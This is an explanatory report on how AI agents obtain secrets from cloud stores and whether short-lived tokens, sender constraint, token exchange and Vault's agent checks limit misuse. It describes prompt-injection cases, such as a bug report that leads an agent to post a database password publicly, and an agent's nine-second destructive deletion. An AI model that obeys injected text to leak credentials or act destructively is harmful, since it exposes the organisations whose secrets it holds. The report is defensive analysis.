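# AI agents and cloud secret stores: whether short-lived identity tokens are enough

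## How software obtains secrets, and what changes when an agent asks

A secret is any value that gives whoever holds it access to something, such as a password, a private cryptographic key, a token, or an API key (the string a program sends to identify itself to another service). AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses the next action and carries it out through tools. Like other programs, they need secrets for tasks such as querying a database or sending mail. Increasingly, they fetch them while they work from a secret store, a service such as AWS Secrets Manager, Azure Key Vault or HashiCorp Vault that keeps secrets encrypted and releases them to callers its policy allows. The usual advice to companies is to replace permanent keys with identity tokens, which are signed statements of who the caller is, valid for minutes or hours. That advice was developed for ordinary software,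 whose developers decide in advance what it will do.

### Secret stores, static secrets and dynamic secrets

Without a secret store, developers tend to write the password into the source code or a configuration file. Anyone who can inspect the application then has the password, and changing it means releasing the application again. AWS presents Secrets Manager as the replacement for this practice. The program fetches the current value from the store at run time, so operators can rotate the secret (replace it on a schedule) without changing the program.

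The store checks every call against written policies. AWS rejects a call unless some policy explicitly allows that caller to take that action on that secret and no policy denies it. If the caller and the secret belong to different AWS accounts, the caller's policy and the secret's own policy must both allow the call. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records each retrieval.

How much this protects secrets depends on how broadly an administrator writes the permission. AWS's ready-made policy for reading secrets covers every secret. An ordinary program whose code fetches one password uses only a small part of that permission, and the rest goes unused unless somebody breaks into the program.

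A static secret works until someone changes or revokes it. HashiCorp's *Why we need dynamic secrets* argues against static secrets that several services share. After a leak, nobody can easily tell which service lost the credential. Replacing it takes coordination among all its users, and revoking it can take several services down at once. A dynamic secret avoids this because the store creates it on request for one caller and withdraws it automatically after a set time. Vault attaches a lease to each dynamic secret and revokes the credential at its source when the lease runs out. For AWS access keys, according to HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke*, Vault immediately deletes the keys from AWS. Values kept in Vault's key-value store get no lease, so a payment company's API key is better protected there than in a configuration file but is still static.

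Dynamic secrets also have drawbacks. In *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*, Lynch and Panchal point out that these secrets make the application depend on Vault being available and open additional database connections. But the company can trace each dynamic credential to one request, which it may not be able to do when several sessions share a rotating password.

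Dynamic credentials can also last for weeks. HashiCorp's *Tune lease TTL* gives an example in which an administrator sets a maximum of 120 days for database credentials and Vault reduces it to 768 hours, or 32 days.

### The first credential

A program has to prove its identity before a secret store will release anything to it. If the proof is another password, that password has to be stored somewhere too, which is known as the bootstrap problem. The usual solution is workload identity, which running software receives on evidence of what it is and where it runs, without a stored password. The platform that started the program has a record of what it started and on which machine, so it can sign a statement confirming both.

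Most of these statements use one of two standards. OpenID Connect began as a way for people to log in to one website with an account from another. An issuer signs a token about the account holder and publishes the public keys that any other service can use to check the signature. The same arrangement works when the account holder is a program. SPIFFE, an open standard designed for software, gives each program a name and a short-lived certificate or signed token that proves it.

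SPIRE is software that issues SPIFFE documents. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*, the SPIRE server can establish a machine's identity from a signed document that AWS, Azure or Google supplies about the machine, from a Kubernetes token, or from a certificate in a security chip. An administrator also registers the properties a program must have to receive a given name.

### One database password, step by step

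Suppose a company's program compiles sales reports and needs the password to one database. The program runs in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it depends on. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, groups them into pods and gives each pod an identity called a service account. The company uses Amazon EKS, AWS's hosted version of Kubernetes. AWS's *Diving into IAM Roles for Service Accounts* describes the exchange below for a program that lists stored files, and only the final calls differ for a program that needs a password.

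In AWS, an administrator first creates a role, which is a named set of permissions, and allows it to read this one secret. The administrator also writes a trust policy that lets AWS lend the role only to a caller whose token comes from this cluster's issuer and names the reporting program's service account.

When the pod starts, an EKS component adds a request for a token to the pod's definition. The cluster's API server, its central control point, signs the token. The token contains the issuer, the service account, the pod, the expiry time and the audience, which is the service meant to accept it, here AWS. The program presents no password at this stage because Kubernetes relies on its own record of which service account the pod runs under. The token lasts 24 hours by default, which is also the maximum for EKS according to a comment in the component's source code on pkg.go.dev. According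 to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, a Kubernetes process on the machine writes the token to a file in the pod and requests a replacement once 80% of its lifetime has passed. The program is responsible for rereading the file.

Next the program sends the token to AWS's Security Token Service. This call requires no AWS credentials, according to AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, so a program that has none can make it. The service checks the token's signature against the cluster's published keys, rejects the token if it has expired, and compares the issuer, audience and service account with what the administrator registered. (EKS changes the private signing key every seven days, according to AWS's *IAM roles for service accounts*.) If everything matches, the program receives temporary credentials (a key identifier, a secret key and a session token) that last one hour by default.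 The program can also attach a policy to the request, which limits the credentials to permissions that both the role and the policy allow.

An outside service that verifies only the signature and dates on a pod's token keeps accepting it until it expires, even if the pod has been deleted, according to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*. The cluster's own API server also checks whether the pod still exists, and refuses the token about a minute after the pod's deletion time.

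The program uses the temporary credentials to sign a request to Secrets Manager. Secrets Manager checks that the credentials are valid and that the role may read this secret and use the key that decrypts it, then returns the password as plain text.

The program now logs in to the database, which checks the password but does not receive any information about the pod, the role or when the temporary credentials expire. If AWS manages the master password of an AWS-hosted database, it rotates that password every seven days by default. AWS's *Rotation schedules* gives every four hours as the fastest schedule for any stored secret, and a secret without rotation set up has no end date. A password copied in the first minute can therefore still open the database days after every token in the exchange has expired.

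| Item | Who checks it | Default lifetime | What an administrator can set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes token for the cluster itself | The cluster's API server | 1 hour | 10 minutes or more, with an optional cap |
| Kubernetes token for AWS, on EKS | AWS's token service | 24 hours | 10 minutes to 24 hours |
| AWS temporary credentials | The AWS service that receives the call | 1 hour | 15 minutes to 12 hours |
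| SPIFFE certificate from SPIRE | The service that receives it | 1 hour | A separate value for each program |
| SPIFFE signed token from SPIRE | The service that receives it | 5 minutes | A separate value for each program |
| Vault login token | Vault | 32 days | A value for each login method |
| AWS-managed database master password | The database | 7 days between rotations | Rotation as often as every 4 hours |

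The figures for the cluster's own token come from Kubernetes' *Projected Volumes*. The Vault figure comes from HashiCorp's *Token TTLs Overview and Relationships* and applies when nobody has set a lifetime. A company that connects its containers to Vault could therefore exchange a one-hour Kubernetes token for a month-long Vault token without anyone having chosen that lifetime. The Kubernetes documentation gives an example of the first step, a two-hour token with Vault as its audience.

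A token can also keep working past its stated lifetime. The cluster token on EKS nominally expires after an hour, but AWS has its clusters' API servers accept such tokens until they are 90 days old, so that programs with old client libraries keep working. The server only marks requests made with tokens more than an hour old in its log. This is still an improvement on Kubernetes' earlier design, in which tokens lasted as long as the service account and named no audience. *KEP-1205* notes that anyone who received one of those tokens could use it to pose as the sender anywhere else.

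AWS now recommends a newer method on EKS called Pod Identity, in which EKS obtains the temporary credentials and delivers them to the pod. This spares administrators a good deal of configuration, but the pod still ends up with the same database password.

### What differs when the caller is an agent

If an agent replaces the reporting program, all the checks still work. They establish which software is calling and whether its role may read the secret. For the reporting program, those checks were almost enough, because a developer had already specified in code what it would do with the password.

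*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats an agent that calls an outside service as one more client application, so the established principles apply and agents do not need an entirely new kind of security. South considers existing standards to work well when the agent stays inside one organisation and its user is present. Difficulties arise when agents act outside those conditions.

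*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, contrasts the largely pre-programmed workflows of traditional software with agents that decide their steps from the task and from whatever they read along the way. An administrator who cannot foresee those steps cannot easily list the secrets the agent will need, and is tempted to allow access to many. South notes the same conflict between authorising a flexible agent in advance and giving it the least access it needs. A broad permission is fairly harmless in a program that only ever fetches one password, but an agent may find a use for the access that such a program would leave unused.

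Much of what agents read comes from strangers, and it can contain prompt injection, which is text that an agent mistakes for instructions. For example, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, the public bug report contains a line telling the reader to post the database password in a comment, and the agent does so. The person who wrote the line needed access only to a page the agent would open, not to the agent itself. Kim and colleagues call this variant indirect prompt injection, and they list access to private repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site, among the things attackers have achieved with prompt injection. Every check in the database example would pass during such an attack, because the call comes from the right pod, with a fresh token, under the right role.

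Agents also act on authority that people delegate to them, often with vague limits. South observes that clicking a button is a clear and auditable grant of intent, while forwarding a long email thread with a short instruction leaves the agent to work out how much it may do. Even without an attacker, an agent can become a confused deputy, which is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. This happens if an intern who cannot read the payroll database asks for the directors' salaries and the reporting agent, which can read it, answers. In the exchange above, AWS can identify the service account but not the intern. AWS does let an issuer write a person's identity into the token, but the Kubernetes token describes a pod. Lynch and Panchal's design for Vault exchanges the user's login token for one that identifies both the user and the agent,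 so that Vault can control access by the user's group membership.

Some agents start other agents and hand them parts of the task. South finds no clear mechanism for narrowing the authority at each handover. Kubernetes restricts helpers even less by default if they run in the same pod, because any container that mounts the token file can read the token. AWS cannot distinguish a helper that uses the token from the agent that started it. Long tasks may also outlast the first token. Someone then has to arrange for renewal, and the agent keeps its access for as long as the renewals continue.

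The old program held the password in memory for as long as it needed to open a connection. An agent that fetches a password through a tool may receive it as text in its context, the material the model uses to produce its next step. The password can then pass into a reply, the arguments of another tool or a log of the session. Kim and colleagues name tool outputs and logging among the routes by which agents leak sensitive data. Some agents also keep memory from one session to the next. A company can keep the secret out of the context by having the tool's own server fetch it, as in Lynch and Panchal's design, or by using a credential broker, a service that adds the credential to an outgoing request so that the agent never sees it.

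### The question and the evidence

Are identity tokens that expire within minutes or hours enough when the holder is an agent that chooses its own actions? If not, what else should the store, or the service behind it, check at the moment of access?

Analysis of the protocols and product designs can settle part of this question, because what a token proves follows from what the issuer puts in it and what the recipient verifies. That analysis can't show how often agents misuse their access. Controlled experiments can measure this, but only for the attacks and tasks that researchers choose. Field measurements show how quickly strangers find and try an exposed credential, and so how short its lifetime must be to make a difference. Incidents show which weaknesses attackers actually used, if the victim published enough detail. Surveys and public consultations record what organisations have deployed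 and what worries them, but they are poor evidence that any particular control works.

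## What a short-lived token proves, and what its expiry limits

A service that receives an identity token usually has no other evidence about the caller. The expiry time only lets the service check that the request came soon enough after the token was issued. The benefit of a short lifetime therefore depends on what else the token proves and how quickly a thief would use a copy.

### What each credential establishes

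*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) compares the credentials available to agents by what each shows about a request. The paper reviews 89 sources and reports no experiments. That matters little for this comparison, because anyone can check a credential's properties against its specification.

A service that receives a static API key cannot tell whether the caller is the intended agent, an intruder on the same machine, or the agent following injected instructions. A bearer token works for anyone who holds it until it expires, while a sender-constrained token also requires proof that the caller holds a particular private key.

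Tokens also differ in what they identify. A workload identity token identifies a running program. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that such a token authenticates the container and not the content, so it gives no assurance about what the program will do next. A delegated user token usually comes from OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application access to an account on another service without sharing the password. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as "send email". Surapani and colleagues note that such a scope does not include the task or the recipient. If a user asks an agent to send one report to one colleague, the token shows the mail service only that the agent may send mail.

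| Credential | What a valid request establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Static key | The caller has the key | Which program is calling, for whom, and whether the key leaked months ago |
| Bearer token | The issuer signed these statements and the token has not expired | Whether the caller is the program that received the token |
| Sender-constrained token | The same, and the caller can sign with the matching private key | Whether hostile code or injected text led to the request |
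| Workload identity token | Which program the platform started, and where | Which user and task the program is acting for |
| Delegated user token | A user allowed this application certain kinds of access | Whether the user wanted this particular action |

The rows overlap, since a workload identity token or a delegated user token can be either a bearer token or a sender-constrained one. An OpenID Connect login token shows that a person logged in, but not that they permitted an agent to do anything. It is therefore not a delegated user token, though the two are easy to confuse.

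Surapani and colleagues conclude that no single type is sufficient for an agent. They would combine workload identity for the program, delegated permission for the resources, proof of possession of a private key to protect against theft, and a structured description of the task. The task description is the hardest part to supply because services have no widely adopted vocabulary for describing the purposes a person has approved.

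### How long a copied token keeps working

If a thief copies a token of lifetime L at a random moment between its issue and its expiry, the token has L/2 left on average. If the thief first uses it after a delay d, it works only if the thief copied it in the first L − d of its life. The chance of that is 1 − d/L when d is shorter than L, and zero otherwise.

| Token lifetime | Used after 10 seconds | After 5 minutes | After 1 hour | After 1 day |
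|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 97% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 minutes | 99% | 67% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 99.7% | 92% | 0 | 0 |
| 12 hours | 99.98% | 99.3% | 92% | 0 |
| 90 days | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.95% | 98.9% |

How fast thieves work determines which column matters, and field measurements can show their speed. Replacing a 90-day key with a 15-minute token cuts the longest time a thief could use a stolen credential by a factor of 8,640. But if an automated thief needs only ten seconds, it lowers the chance of success by about one percentage point.

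Damage can also be quick: one agent completed a destructive deletion in nine seconds. A stolen 15-minute token has seven and a half minutes left on average, enough to carry out a nine-second action fifty times. Even if the token's lifetime L were cut to 20 seconds, a thief who needs ten seconds would still succeed half the time, and the program would need 4,320 tokens a day.

Assuming that a token leaks at a random moment in its lifetime sometimes underestimates how long an attacker can use it. A token that leaks as soon as it is issued has its whole lifetime left. A token that leaks before Kubernetes replaces it at 80% of its lifetime also has more time left than the assumption implies, normally at least a fifth of its lifetime and three fifths on average. For the 24-hour tokens that programs on EKS present to AWS, that means at least 4.8 hours and an average of 14.4.

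Lifetimes add up when a caller can exchange one token for another. A thief with a 24-hour EKS token can wait until just before it expires and then exchange it for AWS credentials. If those credentials last the default one hour, the thief has access until 25 hours after the EKS token was issued, or 36 hours if they last the maximum of 12.

Everything above applies to a thief who copies a token and leaves. An intruder who stays inside the workload can read each replacement token, or request one as the program does. Access then lasts as long as the intruder stays, plus up to L for the last token. If the intruder stays for three days, 15-minute tokens allow at most 72 hours and 15 minutes of access, and one-hour tokens allow at most 73 hours. Switching to the shorter tokens cuts that maximum by only 45 minutes, far less than finding the intruder a day earlier would.

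An attacker who steers an agent through prompt injection does not need to copy a token. The agent makes the requests itself and its software renews the token, so a short token lifetime does almost nothing to limit this attack.

### The case for short lifetimes

Short lifetimes help most when a leaked credential is found late. A credential may sit for months in an old log, a backup or a copy of the source code before anyone finds it. If that delay exceeds the token's lifetime, the finder can't use the token, even if the company never learns that it leaked. Suppose a program takes a new 15-minute token every 15 minutes and writes each one to a log. After 30 days the log contains 2,880 tokens. Someone who reads a copy a day later can use none of them, whereas a static key in the same log would still work.

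Unlike expiry, revocation can't stop a thief from using a token until somebody notices the theft. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) make this point in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. They recommend that access and identity tokens last no more than one hour, with shorter lifetimes for riskier resources and possibly single-use tokens for the most sensitive ones. They also want cloud providers to let customers choose the lifetime, since customers differ in how much risk they can accept.

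Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol through which agents from different companies exchange tasks. Its guidance recommends short-lived tokens but leaves enforcement optional, according to *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025). If a stolen token stays valid for hours, the thief could use it to repeat a hotel reservation, for example.

A company that uses 15-minute tokens has to automate their replacement, which removes much of the coordination that makes shared static secrets hard to change after a leak. Frequent replacement also gives the issuer regular opportunities to withdraw access. In many systems the program holds a longer-lived refresh token, which it uses only to request new access tokens. If the issuer refuses the next request, the program loses access when its current token expires. Galluzzo and Regenscheid favour this arrangement because the provider can stop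 access without making every access token revocable. But the refresh token is then more useful to a thief than an access token, and for software they recommend protecting it with compromise detection and device registration.

Individually issued tokens also make actions easier to trace. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* describes a service that gives each agent its own identity, which by default no other program shares. When an agent acts for a user, the audit log records both. Most of this benefit comes from separate identities, which long-lived credentials could also provide, but a short lifetime does shorten the period investigators need to search for misuse of any one token.

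IDPro, an association of identity-management professionals, regards real-time revocation and sender-constrained tokens as the most secure practice, and suggests short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens for organisations not ready for those measures. Surapani and colleagues treat time limits as less urgent when one organisation runs a single agent with a fixed set of tools. It is reasonable to give elaborate revocation schemes lower priority in that case, but a leaked log endangers a single agent's key as much as any other, and expiry is a simple protection against it.

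### What short lifetimes cost

A task that runs for ten hours needs 40 tokens if each lasts 15 minutes, and ten if each lasts an hour. If one token request in a thousand failed and the program did not retry, about 3.9% of such tasks would be interrupted with the shorter tokens and 1.0% with the longer ones. Retrying removes most of these failures. The rest can interrupt an agent after it has deleted old records but before it has written the new ones.

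Surapani and colleagues describe a further problem when access expires in the middle of a workflow. The agent has to obtain authorization again, but nothing in that step reconstructs why it had access in the first place. If a person must approve each renewal, frequent requests tire them into giving broad "remember my approval" grants, which can last longer than the policy intended.

Short lifetimes also leave an operator less time to repair the issuer if it fails, because every program depends on it for new tokens. A program that renews its 15-minute token at 80% of the lifetime has three minutes left when it asks for the next one. If the issuer fails, the first programs lose access after three minutes and all of them within 15. With one-hour tokens, the first failures come after 12 minutes, and with 24-hour tokens, after nearly five hours.

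Clock drift matters more as lifetimes shrink. The service compares the expiry time with its own clock, so a 15-minute token works for 17 minutes if that clock is two minutes slow and for 13 if it is two minutes fast. A slow clock can also make a new token appear to have been issued in the future, and some services would then reject it. Allowing a tolerance avoids these failures but extends the lifetime, so a five-minute token with a five-minute tolerance can last for ten minutes.

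### Tying a token to a private key

A thief who acts quickly can use a stolen token before it expires, even if its lifetime is as short as is practical. Sender constraint makes a copied token useless without the matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies one way to do this. The program creates a key pair, keeps the private key and uses it to sign its request for a token. The issuer then ties the token to the public key.

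The program signs a new proof for every later request. The proof covers the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The hash is a short value computed from the token, and a different token would not match it. The service checks the signature and confirms that the key in the proof belongs to the token.

Someone who captures both the token and a proof can try to repeat the request at the same address. Fett and colleagues require services to accept a proof only for a limited time, preferably seconds or minutes. Services can also record each proof's unique number and refuse a second use, but this is difficult when many servers handle the same address without shared records.

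Another method is mutual TLS. TLS encrypts secure web connections, and normally only the server proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS the caller does so too, and the issuer ties the token to the caller's certificate. Mutual TLS protects the whole message, whereas a standard DPoP proof does not cover the message body. Fett and colleagues rely on ordinary TLS to protect the body, and they designed DPoP partly for programs in web browsers, where caller certificates work poorly.

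Both methods suit agents because agents can leak text in many ways. If a token enters an agent's context and then a public comment, readers cannot use it without the key. In the exposure model, a thief who has only the token has zero chance of success at any delay.

The protection weakens if hostile code runs where the program runs. Hardware can prevent the code from copying the private key, but Fett and colleagues explain that an attacker can still have the program sign requests for as long as the program is online. An attacker can also create proofs with future dates and use them elsewhere. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates proofs on a bank computer and later uses them on another machine, outside the bank's audit controls.

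A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to contain an unpredictable value that the service recently supplied. If a service doesn't supply such values, Fett and colleagues advise short-lived tokens, because each proof is tied to one token and becomes useless when that token expires. Short lifetimes and sender constraint therefore work better together than alone.

Agents using Google Cloud's agent identity service connect to Google Cloud's own services with mutual TLS by default, and add DPoP when they communicate through its gateway. Their certificates last 24 hours and renew automatically.

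An agent can sometimes read its private key. For agents on Cloud Run, a Google service that runs containers, Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents* shows a command that reads the key from a file inside the workload. If such an agent has a tool for reading files, injected text could lead it to disclose both the key and the token. The copies would pass the same cryptographic check until they expired. An attacker who uses injected text to get the agent to make a harmful request doesn't need the key, because the agent's software signs that request like any other.

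### Secrets and jobs that outlive the token

A short-lived token is often used to fetch a secret that lasts longer. In the database example, a password copied at a random point in its seven-day rotation has three and a half days left on average. A 15-minute token copied at a random point has seven and a half minutes left on average, so the password remains useful 672 times as long. At one request per second, seven and a half minutes is also enough to copy 450 secrets, if the role may read that many.

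The same mismatch appears on Google Cloud, where agents use their identity to retrieve API keys for outside services. The access tokens for Google's own services are sender-constrained, but anyone who obtains a plain API key can use it with an outside service that accepts it. In one configuration, a gateway decrypts users' credentials so that the agent never sees them, which avoids the problem for those credentials.

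Agents also start work that continues without the original token. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give the example of an agent's task that queues a message and makes a reservation with an outside provider. An operator then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so another program can still pick it up and complete the reservation. Scheduled jobs and credentials that the agent created can also survive.

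In simulated tests that involved no real provider, the late action still went through in two runs where the operator only cancelled the task, and in one where the authority was only withdrawn centrally. It failed when the service that would perform the action also installed a barrier against the old authority. The tests are few and were designed to show this effect, so they cannot indicate how often it happens. They do show why an operator cannot treat an expired token as proof that the agent's work has stopped.

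### Ending a token early

A self-contained token carries everything the recipient needs to check it. The recipient verifies the signature and dates without contacting the issuer, so the check is fast and works even when the issuer is down. However, this also means the recipient does not learn if the issuer has revoked the token. Galluzzo and Regenscheid consider it extremely complicated, and perhaps technically impossible, to revoke every access token associated with a compromised user in a distributed system of this kind.

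One remedy is for the recipient to check each token with the issuer, but that adds a network call to every request. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) discusses two alternatives. Agents could use five-minute tokens and lose access at the next renewal, which limits the delay without removing it. Or each token could refer to the token it derives from, and the recipient could check the whole chain. An operator could then cut off one agent and all its helpers, but each further level of delegation would slow the check.

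Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest two draft standards for communicating revocations, Token Status List and Global Token Revocation. Global Token Revocation was still a draft in February 2026, at its sixth numbered revision, according to the reference list of *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026).

Some temporary credentials can be revoked, including those AWS issues for roles. AWS evaluates a role's policies when a call arrives, so a change to the role also affects credentials issued before the change, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. An administrator can also revoke existing sessions, in which case AWS adds a policy to the role that denies every action to sessions that began before a chosen moment.

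This method has two drawbacks for agents. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the denial applies to all users of the role, so stopping one agent interrupts every other program that shares it. The denial also does not affect sessions that begin afterwards, so an intruder who still holds a valid Kubernetes token can exchange it for new credentials and continue, unless the administrator also changes the role's permissions or its trust policy.

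Disabling a departing employee's account in the identity provider may not end their existing AWS session. AWS warns administrators that the session remains valid for its full duration, which can be 12 hours.

### Scope and purpose

A short-lived token keeps all its permissions until it expires. A 15-minute token for an administrator's role gives its holder that role's powers for 15 minutes, and each renewal normally restores the same permissions. Surapani and colleagues report that Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed platform for running agents, uses short-lived credentials and checks policy on every call. But when one agent calls another, it uses its role's permissions, and the platform does not derive a narrower set for the subtask.

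The same pattern appears in their ratings of ten families of controls against seven requirements for agent authorization. Workload identity systems are rated "substantial" for establishing who is calling and for limiting how long access lasts. They are rated "none" for the other five requirements, including explicit delegation, narrowing authority at each handover and checking individual actions. Two authors assigned the ratings from published work, so they are informed judgements, not measurements. The ratings fit the design of these systems, whose purpose is to authenticate programs.

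A valid token also doesn't show whether the action still serves the task. An agent may finish its work with 40 minutes left on its token, or the user may change the instructions. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call can be proper as the first step of a workflow but improper as the fiftieth, even though the token is equally valid at both.

In one proposed test case, a user lets an agent query a database for one hour, then withdraws permission after 45 minutes. The agent tries another query at minute 50. If the database checks only the signature and expiry of a one-hour token, it will allow the query. With 15-minute tokens, the result depends on when the token was last renewed. A token issued at minute 44 would still work until minute 59. To refuse the query reliably, the database or a service in front of it has to check at minute 50 whether the user has withdrawn permission.

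## What should be checked when an agent asks for a secret

A secret store needs facts about the agent, the person and the task to release a password for one job and refuse it for another, and a valid token supplies only some of them. The source of those facts matters more for an agent than for ordinary software, because a model can write a plausible account of who it is and why it needs the password. An administrator should therefore ask who can vouch for each fact and whether the model could have altered it.

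| Fact | Who can vouch for it | Could the model alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | The platform that deployed the agent, if it records the model, instructions and tools | Not the record, though text the agent reads can change its behaviour under the same version |
| Running instance | The platform that started it | No, unless the agent can copy another instance's credentials |
| Person it acts for | The identity provider where the person logged in | Yes, if the agent's own software supplies the name |
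| Chain of delegation | The issuer that approved each handover | Yes, if a helper agent relies on a message about who sent the request |
| Resource and operation | The store, which sees the request itself | Yes, since the model chooses what to ask for |
| Task or approval | The system where a person assigned or approved the work | Yes, if the agent wrote the description |
| Risk signals | The identity provider and monitoring systems | Only if monitoring relies on the agent's own reports |

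An attacker who steers the model can make it request any resource, but the check on the resource still works because the store compares the actual request with a permission that the model did not write.

The store should not release a secret because of the reason an agent gives for needing it. Injected text that leads an agent to request the payroll password can also supply a reason, such as "needed for the monthly report". The store can still log the reason for investigators. A ticket number is better evidence if the store looks up the ticket in the system where a person opened it, and if the agent cannot open tickets itself.

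### Which agent, and which copy of it

Otsuka and colleagues separate four things that people call an AI system's identity: the trained model, the configured agent, the running workload and the authority someone has delegated to it. The configured agent includes its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and credentials. A developer can change any of these without changing the model or the container's name, so a workload token may look the same before and after the change.

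South expects companies to start with an enhanced service account, which is a workload identity with extra fields for the agent's model, provider and version. A store could then refuse production secrets to an agent running a new, untested model. Otsuka and colleagues describe a stricter proposal that puts a hash of the model's parameters and software version into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. This would expose a swapped model but not injected text, which changes what the agent does without changing the parameters.

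Some identifiers prove very little. Agents that use the A2A protocol publish an Agent Card describing their skills and operator. A signature on the card can show who published it, but no third party confirms the contents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely adopted standard for connecting models to tools, has relied on a registration method that lets any program obtain a client identifier. South warns that clients registered this way have no link to a real developer or organisation.

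An agent's identifier also may not single out one running copy. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on workload identity. Its *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) allows an identifier to stand for either a workload, such as an agent, or a single instance of it, depending on local policy. If 20 copies of an agent share one identifier and an attacker takes over one, the store cannot refuse that copy without refusing the other 19.

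### Token exchange: the person and the agent in one token

Many agents reuse the token of the person they work for. The service then logs the agent's actions as the person's, so investigators cannot tell which of them acted. South wants to replace this impersonation with delegation, which is usually done through OAuth token exchange.

The person logs in, which produces a token. The agent sends that token and its own credential to the authorization server. The server verifies both and decides whether this agent may act for this person. If so, it issues a new OAuth token with the person in the "sub" (subject) field and the agent in the "act" (actor) field. The service that receives the new token can apply rules to each and record both in its log.

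The model cannot alter either field without invalidating the signature, but companies currently use their own conventions for representing actors. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft proposal, would standardise the actor field across several kinds of OAuth token.

An agent in a team's chat channel serves several people with different permissions, but its token has only one subject. South knows of no popular protocol for shared agents. As a general rule, the white paper advises matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output. In a channel, that would mean limiting the agent to secrets that every member may read.

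### Rich Authorization Requests: the operation in the token

Rich Authorization Requests, a published OAuth standard, add a structured field called "authorization_details" that describes a token's permissions in more detail than a scope can. For Vault, each entry contains a type, the path of a secret and the permitted operations. An entry can therefore allow an agent to read only a single GitHub token.

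HashiCorp's tutorial *Secure agent permissions with Vault* shows how the entry gets into the token. A script sends the details directly to the authorization server and receives a short-lived reference. The user opens a web address containing that reference, logs in and accepts. They then copy a code from the browser's address bar and run a separate command that exchanges it for a token containing the details.

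How useful this field is depends on who writes the details. If the agent writes them, injected text can lead it to request the production password, and only the server's policy or an attentive user can stop the request. It is safer for fixed software to choose the details based on the type of job, before the model has read anything.

### Vault's three checks

Vault's support for agents became generally available on 1 September 2026 with version 2.1.0 of Vault Enterprise, the paid edition, according to HashiCorp's *Vault 2.x release notes* (2026). A public beta had begun on 17 June. The latest release, 2.2.2, followed on 11 November.

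An administrator first registers the agent in Vault's agent registry. According to HashiCorp's *Agent registry*, each record links the agent to one Vault identity and can include the agent's owner and ceiling policies, which limit what the agent may do for other people. The agent then sends its OAuth token with every request instead of logging in to Vault separately. HashiCorp has tested this arrangement with the identity providers IBM Verify, Auth0, PingFederate, Microsoft Entra and Okta.

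HashiCorp's original announcement described four conditions for access: the human's policy, the agent's own policy, the ceiling and the authorization details. HashiCorp's current documentation, *What is agentic IAM?*, makes the conditions depend on whom the agent acts for. When an agent acts for a person, the human's policy, the ceiling and the authorization details must all allow the request, and Vault ignores the agent's own policy. When an agent acts for itself, Vault applies the agent's own policy and the limits in the token, but not the ceiling.

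In the tutorial, a developer named Danielle can read and change secrets in two folders, one for code repositories and one for production. Her agent reviews proposed code changes and needs a GitHub token to copy the code and post comments. The agent's permission ceiling allows it to read repository secrets and nothing else.

| Request | Human's policy | Ceiling | Authorization details | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
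| Read the GitHub token for Danielle | Allows | Allows | Allow | Released |
| Change the GitHub token for Danielle | Allows | Refuses | Allow | Refused |
| Read the production database password for Danielle | Allows | Refuses | Allow | Refused |
| Read the GitHub token for Danielle, with details that cover only the production password | Allows | Allows | Refuse | Refused |
| Read the GitHub token for a colleague without access to repository secrets | Refuses | Allows | Allow | Refused |

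HashiCorp demonstrates the first four requests. The colleague's request is an added case, and its result follows from the rule that all three checks must pass. The agent's own policy can also cause a refusal. If the agent asks for the GitHub token on its own behalf, access depends on that policy, and the tutorial doesn't give the agent one that allows the read.

The request for the production password shows why the ceiling is useful. The token's details listed the password, which could happen if someone had misconfigured the authorization server or a user had approved a request without reading it. Because the ceiling is stored in Vault, a token that grants too much access cannot override it. The default ceiling also stops an agent from using an administrator's permissions to change its own registry record.

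An agent that sometimes works alone also needs a narrow policy of its own. The ceiling protects only delegated requests, so an agent whose own policy is broad could read far more during an unattended overnight job.

By default, Vault rejects tokens that lack authorization details. Customers can relax this requirement for one agent or for every token from a given configuration, according to HashiCorp's public preview announcement, *Advancing AI agent security in Vault*. If an administrator relaxes it and the token omits the details, the reviewing agent can read every repository secret that Danielle can, not just the GitHub token.

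### What Vault checks again on each request

HashiCorp describes this authorization as "per-request", and according to its *Vault + agentic AI*, Vault evaluates the token's contents each time the agent presents it. If an administrator removes Danielle's access to the GitHub token, the agent's next request for it fails. But the authorization details in the agent's token stay the same until it expires, so an agent allowed to read a secret can read it repeatedly, even after Danielle has cancelled the review.

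The token's lifetime may be longer than administrators expect. According to the tutorial, tokens will last minutes instead of days or weeks. But its sample Auth0 token, issued before the step that adds authorization details, expires after 24 hours. The company has to set the shorter lifetime at its identity provider.

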